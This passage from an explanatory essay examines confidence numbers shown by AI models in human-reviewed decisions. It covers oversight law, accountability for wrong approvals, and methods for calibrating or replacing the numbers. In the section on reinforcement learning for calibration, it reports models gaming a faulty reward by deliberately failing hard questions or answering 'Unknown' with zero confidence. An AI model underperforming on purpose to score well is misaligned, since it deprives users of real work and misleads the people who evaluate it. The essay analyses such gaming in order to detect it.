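Suppose the insurer pays its vendor a bonus if 90% of letters pass without review. The vendor could earn it by improving the assistant, but it could also earn it without correcting any labels, by rewording the prompt so that the model outputs higher numbers or by adding 0.05 to every score. The insurer's own managers could lower the threshold, and during the flood they would have a good excuse because 311 letters are arriving and the clerks can read only 200.

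The OCBC tests show how much a looser standard can raise the share. The table below gives the results for real invoices with the researchers' best score. The last column is the product of the first two, which is the largest number of errors the standard allows.

| Errors allowed among approved values | Values approved | Errors allowed per 1,000 values read |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 49.4% | 49 |
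| 20% | 66.5% | 133 |

A manager who had to raise automation from 28% to 66% could do it without buying or improving anything. The software would approve more than twice as many values, but up to nine times as many errors could get through. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the automated share only at a fixed error limit. A higher share at the same limit is an improvement, provided that someone independent of the people who benefit from it checks the error rate.

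Targets for reviewers can be just as harmful. A clerk judged on how many letters they clear in an hour has a reason to accept the assistant's label without reading the letter, so review catches a smaller share of errors. A contractor paid for each review, by contrast, would profit from scores that are too low, and the insurer would pay for checks it doesn't need.

None of these studies followed an organization that set such a target, so we don't know how often vendors or managers respond in these ways. An insurer could check its own records for signs of this. If the share of letters above the threshold rises after a bonus starts, but the assistant's accuracy on a random sample of letters stays the same, the rise probably comes more from changes to the scores or the threshold than from better work.

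## Who is accountable when a confident answer is wrong

When a reviewer approves a wrong answer and it harms someone, the people involved look up what the system recorded. Suppose a tenant in England asks her council for emergency housing after her bathroom ceiling collapses. An AI assistant labels each application "urgent" or "not urgent", summarizes the file and shows a confidence number. An official must approve every label. A manager has decided that officials must read the whole file if the number is below 0.85 but may otherwise rely on the summary.

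The assistant labeled this application "not urgent" with a confidence of 0.92. According to the log, an official approved the label 11 seconds after opening the application. The summary left out a doctor's letter saying that damp in the flat was making the tenant's son seriously ill, which made the case urgent under the council's own policy. The family spent three more weeks in the flat before anyone noticed.

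### What each party can say

The vendor has the easiest defense. If the assistant is calibrated, about 8 of every 100 answers marked 0.92 are wrong, so one wrong answer doesn't show a fault. The tenant's complaint doesn't show one either, because people complain about wrong answers, and the council would eventually get a complaint like hers whether the 0.92 was accurate or far too high. The vendor can also point out that an official approved the label.

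With the log, the manager can show that the official followed the rule, but can also be asked to justify the rule. A threshold of 0.85 makes sense if a wrong label costs about 6.7 times as much as reading the file. If reading a file takes £9 of staff time, the manager has in effect put the cost of three weeks in a damp flat at £60.

The official can say that the rule allowed them to rely on the summary. Approving an application in eleven seconds still looks careless, and the approval is under the official's name. The log doesn't show the workload, but the official may have had 120 applications that day. Reading each file for 15 minutes would have taken 30 hours, and a seven-hour day allows only three and a half minutes for each.

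The tenant has to show that the council handled her application badly, and she may never learn that there was a confidence score. The eleven seconds help her case, but the council can point to the 0.92, which looks like the result of a method.

### The reviewer as crumple zone

The official is what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organization behind it.

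One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean the valve had closed, and much of the blame later fell on them. The council's official may have made a similar mistake by reading 0.92 as the chance that the label was right, when the software was displaying something else.

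Ben Green makes a related argument about government policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and found that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He also found that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to justify, because a human seems to be in charge, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would review that justification before the agency could adopt the system.

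The official can cite a high confidence number as an excuse, but the number can also make their position worse. The experiments on over-reliance suggest that it encourages quick approval, which looks bad in the log.

The less control the official had, the more these arguments excuse them. An official with 120 files and no time to read them is a crumple zone, but one who had ten files and approved each in eleven seconds was careless and can fairly be blamed. The log for the tenant's application would contain the same entries in both cases.

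### When the number becomes evidence

A recorded number also arguably makes it easier to hold a vendor or an office to account, because people can check it against outcomes later. Suppose the council draws a random sample of 400 approved labels marked 0.92, has experienced staff read the files, and finds that 300 were right. A calibrated assistant would have been right about 368 times. The vendor can no longer say that the tenant's case was one of the eight errors expected in every hundred labels. If the manager received this result in March and kept the threshold until June, the manager has to explain the delay. The official, however, has evidence that the council supplied a misleading number.

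The argument only works if the council keeps much more than the log in the example:

| What to record | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|
| The event the number refers to, how the software calculated it, and the versions of the model and prompt | Whether the vendor can say that 0.92 never meant the chance of a correct label |
| The threshold, who set it, when and why | Whether the manager weighed the harm of a wrong label |
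| What the official saw, opened and changed, and how many cases they had that day | Whether the official was careless or had no time |
| The correct label for a random sample of approved cases | Whether the number was accurate |
| All test results, with the dates when the vendor and the council received them | Who knew about the problem before the harm |

The sample has to be random and include answers that nobody questioned. If the council learns the correct label only after a complaint, nearly every case it examines will be an error, so it can't work out how often the assistant is right.

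Ordinary software logs tend to give a one-sided record of who contributed to an error. They record the reviewing official's clicks to the second, because the software needs a user's name and a time, but they don't automatically record the meeting where a manager decided how many officials to employ, or the email in which a vendor's engineer warned that the scores were too high. An organization that keeps only these logs will therefore have the most evidence about the reviewing official.

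Good records may also achieve little if the law or the contract protects the vendor. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that AI developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. Those organizations are often less powerful and less able to identify risks. The committee wants whoever is best able to prevent the harm to be responsible for it. In the council's case, the vendor could be responsible for the wording of the prompt and the council for the number of staff.

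### Proving that someone relied too much

The EU's AI Act divides responsibilities in a way that makes it difficult to hold anyone legally responsible for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act explicitly requires only the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. But the bias occurs at the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The provider controls the screen design and instructions, while the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how much people rely on the output.

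Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could read this duty together with the provider's, so that deployers must also address automation bias as far as they control its causes. The Act allows that reading but doesn't state it.

A provider might try to comply by adding a warning about automation bias to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this as insufficient, because the Act requires oversight to be effective. They also see the opposite risk, that a provider could protect itself by designing the system to make overseers doubt its answers. A vendor that shows confidence numbers could do this most easily by lowering them. The council would then suffer the consequences when its officials overturned correct labels.

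Even with a clear duty, someone would have to prove that bias had occurred, and a single decision is rarely enough to prove it. The official who approved the tenant's label in eleven seconds may have trusted the 0.92 too much, been tired, or read the summary properly and agreed with it. Psychologists usually establish a bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and recreating an office's working conditions for a court case would probably be too slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect lawyers to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information given to overseers and check the time stamps for signs of inattention.

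It may also be unclear what an unbiased overseer would have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier use the example of hiring software whose provider promises that no group's selection rate will fall below 80% of the highest group's. The software invites four of ten men and three of ten women. The resulting ratio of 75% breaks the provider's rule, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer who considers the result fair may be biased toward the software or may disagree with the rule, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. The council's case is easier because its own policy settles what the label should have been.

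### Checklists and planted errors

A regulator could try to check the council's oversight before anything goes wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of doing so. An auditor could use a checklist with items such as whether the overseer has been trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers work with the system for a while and measure how many of its errors they detect and correct.

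Checklists take little effort, but an organization can pass one without having effective oversight. "The screen shows a confidence number" would be an easy item to tick, even if the number is uninformative. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organization could later justify whatever it did as the best possible option.

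The council would get much better evidence from a direct test, such as mixing 50 deliberately mislabeled old applications into an official's practice queue. If the official corrected ten of them, the detection rate would be 20%, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 31%. That would be enough to show that the council couldn't rely on this official to catch most errors.

Finding out whether the number contributes to the problem would take more work. Suppose hiding it would raise the detection rate from 20% to 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the council would need roughly

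$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.7)}{(0.3 - 0.2)^2} \approx 290$$

wrong labels with the number on the screen and another 290 without it. A large agency could spread this over many officials, but a small council might not manage it. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two methods, with a direct test when a checklist gives an unclear result.

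### Human review as a reason for fewer safeguards

Some rules require fewer safeguards when a person makes the final decision. A 2025 memo from the US Office of Management and Budget sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. A system is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include an impact assessment, staff training and a chance for affected people to appeal, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive them.

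In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) accuses the Department of Homeland Security of using this definition as a loophole. Froude is an analyst at Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group. By her account, the memo presumes that several tools in the department's public inventory of AI uses are high-impact. The department classified them as not high-impact because its staff don't rely fully on the output when they decide or act.

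One of Froude's examples is a surveillance tower at the border that detects moving objects, assesses whether they are likely to be people, and alerts agents. She quotes the inventory's argument that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item it was trained to detect". She replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go.

Her general claim, that nobody can review an AI's output independently after seeing it, goes too far. In the experiments on displayed confidence, people rejected many AI suggestions, including correct ones. But her point about the tower doesn't depend on it. An agent who receives an alert can decide that the object is a cow, but can't review a person the tower failed to flag. The memo also refers to *a* principal basis, not the only one, so having a human make the final decision doesn't settle the question. The department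 could provide better evidence by publishing how many patrols start with an alert and how often agents decide not to act on one.

The AI Act has a similar gap. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a provider can decide for itself that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. One permitted ground is that the system isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. No authority checks this decision before the system goes on sale. A provider that uses the exemption has no duty to address automation bias, even though automation bias could be what makes the human review ineffective.

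Since February 2026, people in the UK have had specific rights when an organization makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that they can get information about the decision, respond to it, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards don't extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, so the tenant could lose them if the official's eleven-second approval counts as meaningful.

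European data protection law has taken a less formal approach. In a 2023 case about credit scores from the German company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's final decision depended decisively on the score. If it did, according to Laux and Ruschemeier, the score can count as an automated decision even if a person had the power to decide otherwise.

Under such a test, the council's records would be important evidence. Suppose the assistant is right on 95% of applications and officials approve 99.6% of its labels. In every 1,000 applications, the assistant makes 50 errors and officials overturn 4 labels. Even if all 4 were wrong, officials caught at most 8% of the errors. A court could reasonably doubt that people who catch so few errors are making the decision.

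### A summary without a published accuracy figure

Leaving out the confidence number doesn't by itself make an organization more accountable. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a tool that the service recorded in the government's public register of algorithms in October. The tool reads the evidence in a referral and writes a summary with citations to the documents. Illingworth found no published figure for how often the summaries are right.

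According to the record, as Illingworth quotes it, caseworkers still review the evidence and make every decision. The record lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk, with training, guidance, mandatory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks as safeguards. The service says in its business plan for the year (DBS, 2026) that it wants AI to reduce manual effort and improve accuracy. Without a published measurement, outsiders can't tell whether the summaries improve accuracy.

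The service tested the tool on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases, and finally on about 140 real ones. Even if none of the 140 summaries had contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still have been as high as about 2.1%. At that rate, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no serious errors in 140 cases. The service receives about 1,200 cases a month, so there could be about 25 seriously flawed summaries a month.

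The caseworkers have far more time than the council's official. About 16 people share the referrals, so each handles three or four cases per working day. If they read the source documents, they can find a page that the summary missed. Illingworth doubts that they will always read them, and notes that the automated checks can't detect this kind of error. Those checks compare the summary with the passages the software retrieved, so a summary can pass even if the software never retrieved the most important page. A confidence number based on the same passages would also miss the error.

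Accountability also depends on which way the error goes. When the service is minded to bar someone, it sends them a letter with the evidence and gives them eight weeks to respond, so they can point out a mistake. If a flawed summary leads a caseworker to close a case that should have continued, nobody receives a letter, and the service would probably discover the error only if it rechecked a sample of closed cases or if the person later harmed someone.

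Measuring errors isn't sufficient either. The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews, and 45 of them (22%) failed (Illingworth, 2026, *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*). But the Home Office doesn't tell claimants about the summary or let them see it, so they can't correct it if it's wrong.

*AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), by the digital rights organization Open Rights Group, criticizes the Home Office for not requiring caseworkers to compare the AI's output with the original material, so that the quality of oversight depends on the individual caseworker. The group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) also finds no adequate assessment of how the tools affect the quality of decisions. Illingworth adds that neither of the Home Office's two asylum tools is on the public register.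 Central government departments are supposed to use the register, but the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* allows exemptions, so the tools' absence doesn't prove that the Home Office broke the rules.

### The duty to ask what the output is worth

Under English law, the tenant can make an argument without proving automation bias or blaming the official. It comes from *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977), a case about schools that Huq applies to AI.

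A newly elected council in Tameside dropped its predecessor's plan to replace the local grammar schools, which select pupils by ability. The education secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time for the new school year, because teachers had threatened not to cooperate. He considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan. Lord Diplock, one of the judges who heard the case, considered whether the education secretary had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The education secretary knew about the teachers' threat but hadn't found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, and Lord Diplock concluded that he hadn't informed himself adequately.

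Huq argues that when AI materially influences an official decision, this duty should cover both the facts of the individual case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much the authority has to ask depends on the law it is applying and how heavily it relies on the system. The council in the example is in much the same position as the minister. It knows the screen showed 0.92, but not how often labels marked 0.92 are right.

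The duty has limits. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the court explained that what to investigate is mainly up to the authority, and that failing to inquire further isn't unlawful just because doing so would have been sensible. A court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. The missing information must be so central that the decision is irrational without it.

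The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this lenient standard is adequate for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate. If an authority relies heavily on a recommendation, information about how reliable the recommendation is may become central to a rational decision, so the authority has to find out more even though the legal test stays the same.

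Other writers give some support to a demanding reading. Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy*, discusses a recent case suggesting that the duty is stricter than lawyers had thought for some decisions to detain migrants, and so can vary with the kind of decision. Browne Jacobson's *AI in local decision making*, a law firm's note for councils, applies Tameside to AI and warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it can't explain the origin, relevance or quality of key inputs.

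The council could defend itself well if its officials read every file and used the confidence number only to decide which to open first. Its actual rule is harder to defend because it let officials skip any file with a number above 0.85, and nobody read the doctor's letter because of that untested number. A judge might still find the rule rational, for example if the council had tested the summaries thoroughly and found few omissions.

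Huq's argument would also change the incentives of an organization that avoids testing its numbers because it wants them as protection against criticism. If the duty to inquire covers AI systems, failing to test can itself make the decision unlawful. The duty also falls on the council as a whole, so the council can't answer the tenant by disciplining the official.

If the tenant won, the court would normally set the decision aside and the council would have to decide again. She would get a proper reading of her file, but the vendor would not have to answer for the 0.92 in those proceedings. The council would have to pursue the vendor separately under their contract, and would need the random sample of 400 labels to do so.

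## How to repair the number or do without it

An insurer whose confidence number fails a test can correct the number, ask the vendor for a model that produces better ones, have the software return several possible labels instead of one, or show clerks something other than a percentage. Nearly all of these options require letters whose correct labels a person has confirmed, and a display that looks more exact requires more of them.

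### Correcting the number on local letters

Recalibration changes the number after the model has produced it and leaves the model alone. The insurer takes letters with known labels, compares the assistant's numbers with how often it was right, and fits a formula that converts one into the other. The simplest formula, temperature scaling, has a single adjustable value *T*:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = \frac{1}{T}\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

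Here *c* is the assistant's number and *v* is the corrected one. A *T* above 1 pulls every number toward 50%. If letters marked 0.98 are right 90% of the time, *T* is about 1.8, and the 0.92 on the policyholder's letter becomes 0.80. Another common formula, Platt scaling, adds a second adjustable value that moves all the numbers up or down. Li and Steyvers used the same equation to describe how people learn to correct a biased AI.

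Neither formula changes the order of the letters, so the AUROC stays the same and the clerks learn nothing new about which ones to open.

A correction can also fail when the cases change. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this with 13 language models that rated how likely another model's answers were to be correct. The answers came from eight kinds of task, such as school mathematics, summaries and computer code. Platt scaling fitted on one task and used on another did harm in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 checked answers from the new task did harm in 9%. The two corrections also used different formulas, which may explain part of the gap, and each test covered only 24 answers. Still, almost any organization could check 16 answers and try this.

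Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new cases without either checked answers or further assumptions. Suppose the insurer starts to receive handwritten letters, and the assistant marks them all 0.92. It may label every letter correctly or get half of them wrong, and the insurer can't tell which until someone checks some of the letters. The safest corrected number is 0.75, which is off by 25 points in either case.

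Comparing the assistant's accuracy on old and new letters doesn't solve the problem. In the main experiment, the difference in accuracy between two tasks was only weakly related to how badly a correction transferred, with a correlation of 0.25 and an interval that included zero. Measuring accuracy on the new letters also requires checking some of them, and the insurer could use those checked letters to fit a new correction.

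Image classifiers have the same weakness. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recalibration helped on ordinary and slightly degraded images but could make the numbers worse on severely degraded ones. So after a flood, last year's correction might make the insurer's numbers worse.

### Training a model to state better numbers

A vendor with access to the model itself can also train it to state its confidence truthfully. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce the ones that scored well. Reasoning models usually receive 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident error is not penalized.

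Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the squared error of the stated confidence *q*, which is the same quantity that the Brier score averages:

$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

As before, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer now earns −0.81 if stated with 0.9 confidence and −0.04 if stated with 0.2. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was 62.1%, against 63.0% with the usual reward, and the calibration error was 0.03, against 0.37. On six other sets of questions the error was 0.21, which is much better than the 0.46 from ordinary training but still too large for anyone to take the confidence numbers literally.

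The balance between the two parts of the reward matters because, if the reward were based on squared error alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero. When a model has a chance *p* of answering correctly and reports *p* as its confidence, the squared error gives an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong.

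*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) showed that this happens in practice. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training on a similar set of questions with missing paragraphs.

| Reward | Expected reward for a truthful number | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
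| Correctness only | *p* | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | −*p*(1 − *p*) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and twice the squared error | *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and the squared error | *p*² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |

If a model would get a question right 30% of the time, a truthful attempt earns −0.12 on average under the third reward and a deliberate failure earns 0, so the model does better by failing. Under the fourth, the attempt earns 0.09. Some models trained with a faulty reward replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. The third reward lowered accuracy very little on one collection of mathematics problems but eliminated nearly all of it on another.

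A vendor could therefore advertise a low calibration error for an assistant that no longer makes a real attempt at difficult letters. The insurer can detect this by comparing the assistant's accuracy before and after the training. Tan and colleagues also note that their method treats each answer as entirely right or entirely wrong. This suits the insurer's labels much better than its summaries. They add that grading mistakes can distort the confidence the model learns.

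Even a sound reward can only teach a model about confidence numbers that it sometimes produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three open models put fewer than 5% of their answers below 0.5 before this kind of training, even though many of the answers were wrong. If a model outputs 0.95 in 99 of 100 tries, it almost never receives the higher reward that 0.40 would have earned. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its calibration error fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

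They first widen the range of numbers the model gives. The model answers each training question 50 times, and each answer gets a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The researchers then train the model on equal numbers of examples for each target, and let it imitate the reasoning only from right answers. With this step added before the same reinforcement learning, the calibration error was 0.09 instead of 0.14 on mathematics, and 0.18 instead of 0.31 on general questions. The AUROC rose by four points on mathematics, to 0.86, but by only two on general questions, to 0.71. The insurer's letters are even less like mathematics than those general questions are, so the insurer would still have to check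 the numbers on its own letters.

### Returning a set of answers

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and promises that the sets will contain the right label in, say, 95% of cases. It works with any model that assigns a number to each option, and the procedure is short:

1. The insurer takes 99 letters with known labels and notes the probability the assistant gave to the *right* label for each.
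2. It sorts these probabilities and takes the fifth lowest as the cut-off.
3. For each new letter, the software returns every label whose probability is at least that high.

If the new letter is of the same kind as the old ones, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it falls below the cut-off at most five times in 100. If the cut-off is 0.04, the policyholder's letter, with 0.92 for "water damage" and 0.02 for each other label, gets only "water damage". A letter with 0.55 for "water damage" and 0.41 for "accommodation costs" gets both labels, and the clerk knows which two to choose between.

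The guarantee holds even if the assistant's numbers are bad, but then the sets are large. If an assistant always gives its first choice 0.90 and each of the four others 0.025, and is right 90% of the time, the software has to return all five labels for every letter to reach 95%. The clerk can see at once that this is useless, which is an advantage over a screen that shows "0.90".

The 95% is an average over all letters. If nine letters in ten are typed, the sets could contain the right label for 98% of typed letters and only 68% of handwritten ones and still average 95%. The 95% is also an average over possible choices of the 99 letters, so the true coverage for any particular choice can easily be a few points higher or lower. A free-text summary has no short list of alternatives, so applying the method to one takes a good deal of extra work.

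The guarantee no longer holds if the kind of mail the insurer receives changes. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a different calibration method whose guarantee also fails when new cases don't resemble old ones. That method still had a lower calibration error than token probabilities when the language of the questions changed (0.08 against 0.14). A method can therefore still be useful without its guarantee, but the insurer would again need checked letters to find out.

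### What two decimal places cost

The number of letters the insurer has to check depends on the margin of error it will accept. If it checks 50 answers and 90% are correct, the 95% margin is about 8 points either way, so the true figure could be as low as 82% or as high as 98%. Shrinking the margin to 2 points takes about 860 checked answers, and 1 point takes about 3,500.

Telling two numbers apart is harder still. Suppose one letter shows 0.87 and the next shows 0.91, and these are the true rates for letters with those numbers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the insurer would need

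$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.87\times 0.13 + 0.91\times 0.09)}{(0.91-0.87)^2} \approx 960$$

checked letters marked 0.87 and another 960 marked 0.91. If one letter in a hundred gets each number, that means waiting for 96,000 letters. Few organizations will ever do this, so a screen that shows the two numbers side by side usually claims a difference that nobody has tested.

A reasonable objection to this calculation is that recalibration fits one smooth curve through all the numbers instead of estimating each one separately. That is why 16 checked answers can be enough to help. But the difference between 0.87 and 0.91 then depends on the curve having the right shape, and 16 answers are too few to confirm that.

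The next table assumes that the insurer has checked 1,000 letters, spread evenly over the values its screen can show, with accuracy near 90%.

| Values the screen can show | Checked letters for each value | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 19 points |
| 20 | 50 | 8 points |
| 10 | 100 | 6 points |
| 4 | 250 | 4 points |
| 1 (overall accuracy) | 1,000 | 2 points |

Coarser numbers also rank answers nearly as well. Wang and colleagues trained their model to state its confidence in four formats. On mathematics, steps of 0.01 gave an AUROC of 0.863 and steps of 0.05 gave 0.861. A scale from 0 to 9 gave 0.841, and the words "low", "medium" and "high" gave 0.796. The finest scale had the best calibration, so there is some reason to keep it inside the software, but much less reason to print it.

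Readers also judge how precise a number is from its form. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on how people talk about uncertainty. Listeners treat round numbers as approximate and other numbers as exact, so saying 50 when the figure is 52 is acceptable, but saying 52 when it is 50 can seem misleading. A clerk who knows that a colleague's "about 90%" is an estimate may well read "0.91" as a measurement.

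### Tested rates and bands

The most defensible replacement is a record of how often similar answers were right, with an interval. The insurer could report that 288 of 300 checked "water damage" labels were right (94% to 98%), as were 39 of 50 "accommodation costs" labels (67% to 89%). The clerk, or at least the manager, can see from the second label's wider interval that the insurer has checked too few of those letters.

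To distinguish letters with the same label, the insurer can sort them into a few bands by the model's number and show each band's record. In the earlier example, where the assistant marks 800 letters 0.98 and 200 letters 0.58, the insurer would show two messages, "98% of letters in this group were right (97% to 99%)" and "58% of letters in this group were right (51% to 65%)". The insurer should set the band boundaries before the test or use separate letters to set them. Otherwise, it can move them until the results look good.

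None of the user studies discussed here tested a band shown with its record. In the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, people followed the labels "high" and "low" even when the advice was wrong, so a band without a record could mislead a clerk as easily as a percentage does. A record gives the clerk something to question, such as whether the tests included any handwritten letters.

### Words

Words such as "likely" avoid false precision, but readers interpret them very differently. In the studies that Ulmer and colleagues review, people use "possible", and understand it, to mean probabilities from 17% to 89%. They also take the word to mean a higher probability when it refers to a serious illness than when it refers to an equally common mild one.

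Officially defining words like "likely" helps less than one might hope. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment with NATO's scale, only 40% of the participants who got just the word "likely" or "unlikely" gave a best estimate inside the official range. Of those who got the range in percentages (60% to 90% for "likely", 10% to 40% for "unlikely"), with or without the word, 69% did. The median estimates for the two words alone were almost the same, both close to 50%.

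Of the participants who got only the word, 37% answered 50% or within a point of it, compared with 6% of those who got only percentages. The forecast may have contributed, because it said that *half* of a group of civilians would survive or die. But percentages still worked better when the researchers left out the participants who answered around 50%. Participants could also reopen the scale before they answered, and those who got only the word did better if they looked.

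The percentages in this experiment were ranges 30 points wide, so the result supports telling a clerk "60% to 90%" instead of "likely", but it doesn't support giving a precise figure like "0.92". Even the ranges didn't work for everyone, since almost a third of the people who were shown "60% to 90%" or "10% to 40%" gave a best estimate outside that range.

Models use such words inconsistently too. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models on questions from 11 datasets. It measured how consistent each model's repeated answers were when the model used a given phrase, such as "I think". If a model used "perhaps" differently from people but always in the same way, an organization could learn to translate it. Such translation worked fairly well within one dataset. But when the researchers used a phrase's meaning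 in one dataset to predict the model's consistency in another, the average error for GPT-5 rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

For most models, the order of the phrases looked more stable largely because sentences with no such phrase reliably ranked at the top. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation between datasets for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Whether a model hedges at all therefore seems more informative than which words it uses.

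### Declining to answer

A model can also leave the label blank when it is unsure. Tan and colleagues describe a scoring scheme by Kalai and colleagues that makes a blank the better choice whenever the model's chance of being right is below a chosen threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model that is right 80% of the time would lose an average of one point per answer and should leave the label blank.

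A blank label is hard to misread, and it stops a clerk from approving a bad label in a hurry. But the model still needs a good confidence signal to choose which labels to leave blank, and it will choose the wrong ones if the signal is uninformative. Leaving labels blank also hides the signal from the team and fixes the threshold in advance. With confidence numbers, a team that has time for 200 letters can read the 200 with the lowest numbers. If the model leaves 350 labels blank instead, the team can't tell which letters to read first.

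### Marks on doubtful passages

For a long answer, the most useful thing to know is often where it might be wrong. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a display that marks doubtful details in a text, ranks them by priority, explains what might be wrong with each, and suggests how to check it. They compared it with a simpler display that labeled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Eighteen people used both displays to check AI-written texts before passing them to a teammate, with only five checks available each time.

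| | Marked passages | Label for each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on passages without an error | 0.13 of 5 | 1.75 of 5 |
| Correct judgments about the checked passages | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |

The difference in correct judgments wasn't statistically significant, but the others were. Both displays used the same estimates for single passages, so much of the benefit probably came from turning the estimates into a list of things to check. The researchers also chose texts with a moderate number of errors. In a nearly flawless text, such a list would send people to more passages that are fine.

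Six participants worried that the marks broke up their reading, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked text very carefully. Reading the unmarked text carelessly is dangerous with summaries because software can't mark what a summary leaves out, such as the doctor's letter in the English council's case.

### Naming the missing fact

The policyholder wants to know whether the insurer will pay for a hotel. If the model writes "This depends on whether her policy includes temporary accommodation, and the policy isn't in the file", the clerk knows to get the policy, which wouldn't be clear from "0.70".

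*CURE-AI* (Zikos, Chandrasekaran and Sha, 2026) proposes this approach for hospitals. If the system's uncertainty is high and it can identify missing data, it requests the data. If the data are complete and the uncertainty comes from variation between patients, it reports to the doctor that more tests won't help. It hands the decision to a person when its uncertainty multiplied by the risk to the patient exceeds a limit, so the same uncertainty can lead to different actions for a rash and a suspected stroke. The framework is a design, and the paper reports no test with clinicians.

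The design depends on separating uncertainty that more information would remove from uncertainty that would remain. Ulmer and colleagues warn that practical methods for doing this are often unreliable. If a system wrongly indicates that more information wouldn't help, a doctor might not order a useful test. A system that assigns high confidence to a wrong answer also won't prompt anyone for the missing fact. But a request for a particular document has an advantage over a percentage, because a clerk can get the document and see whether it changes the answer.

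### When there is no event to predict

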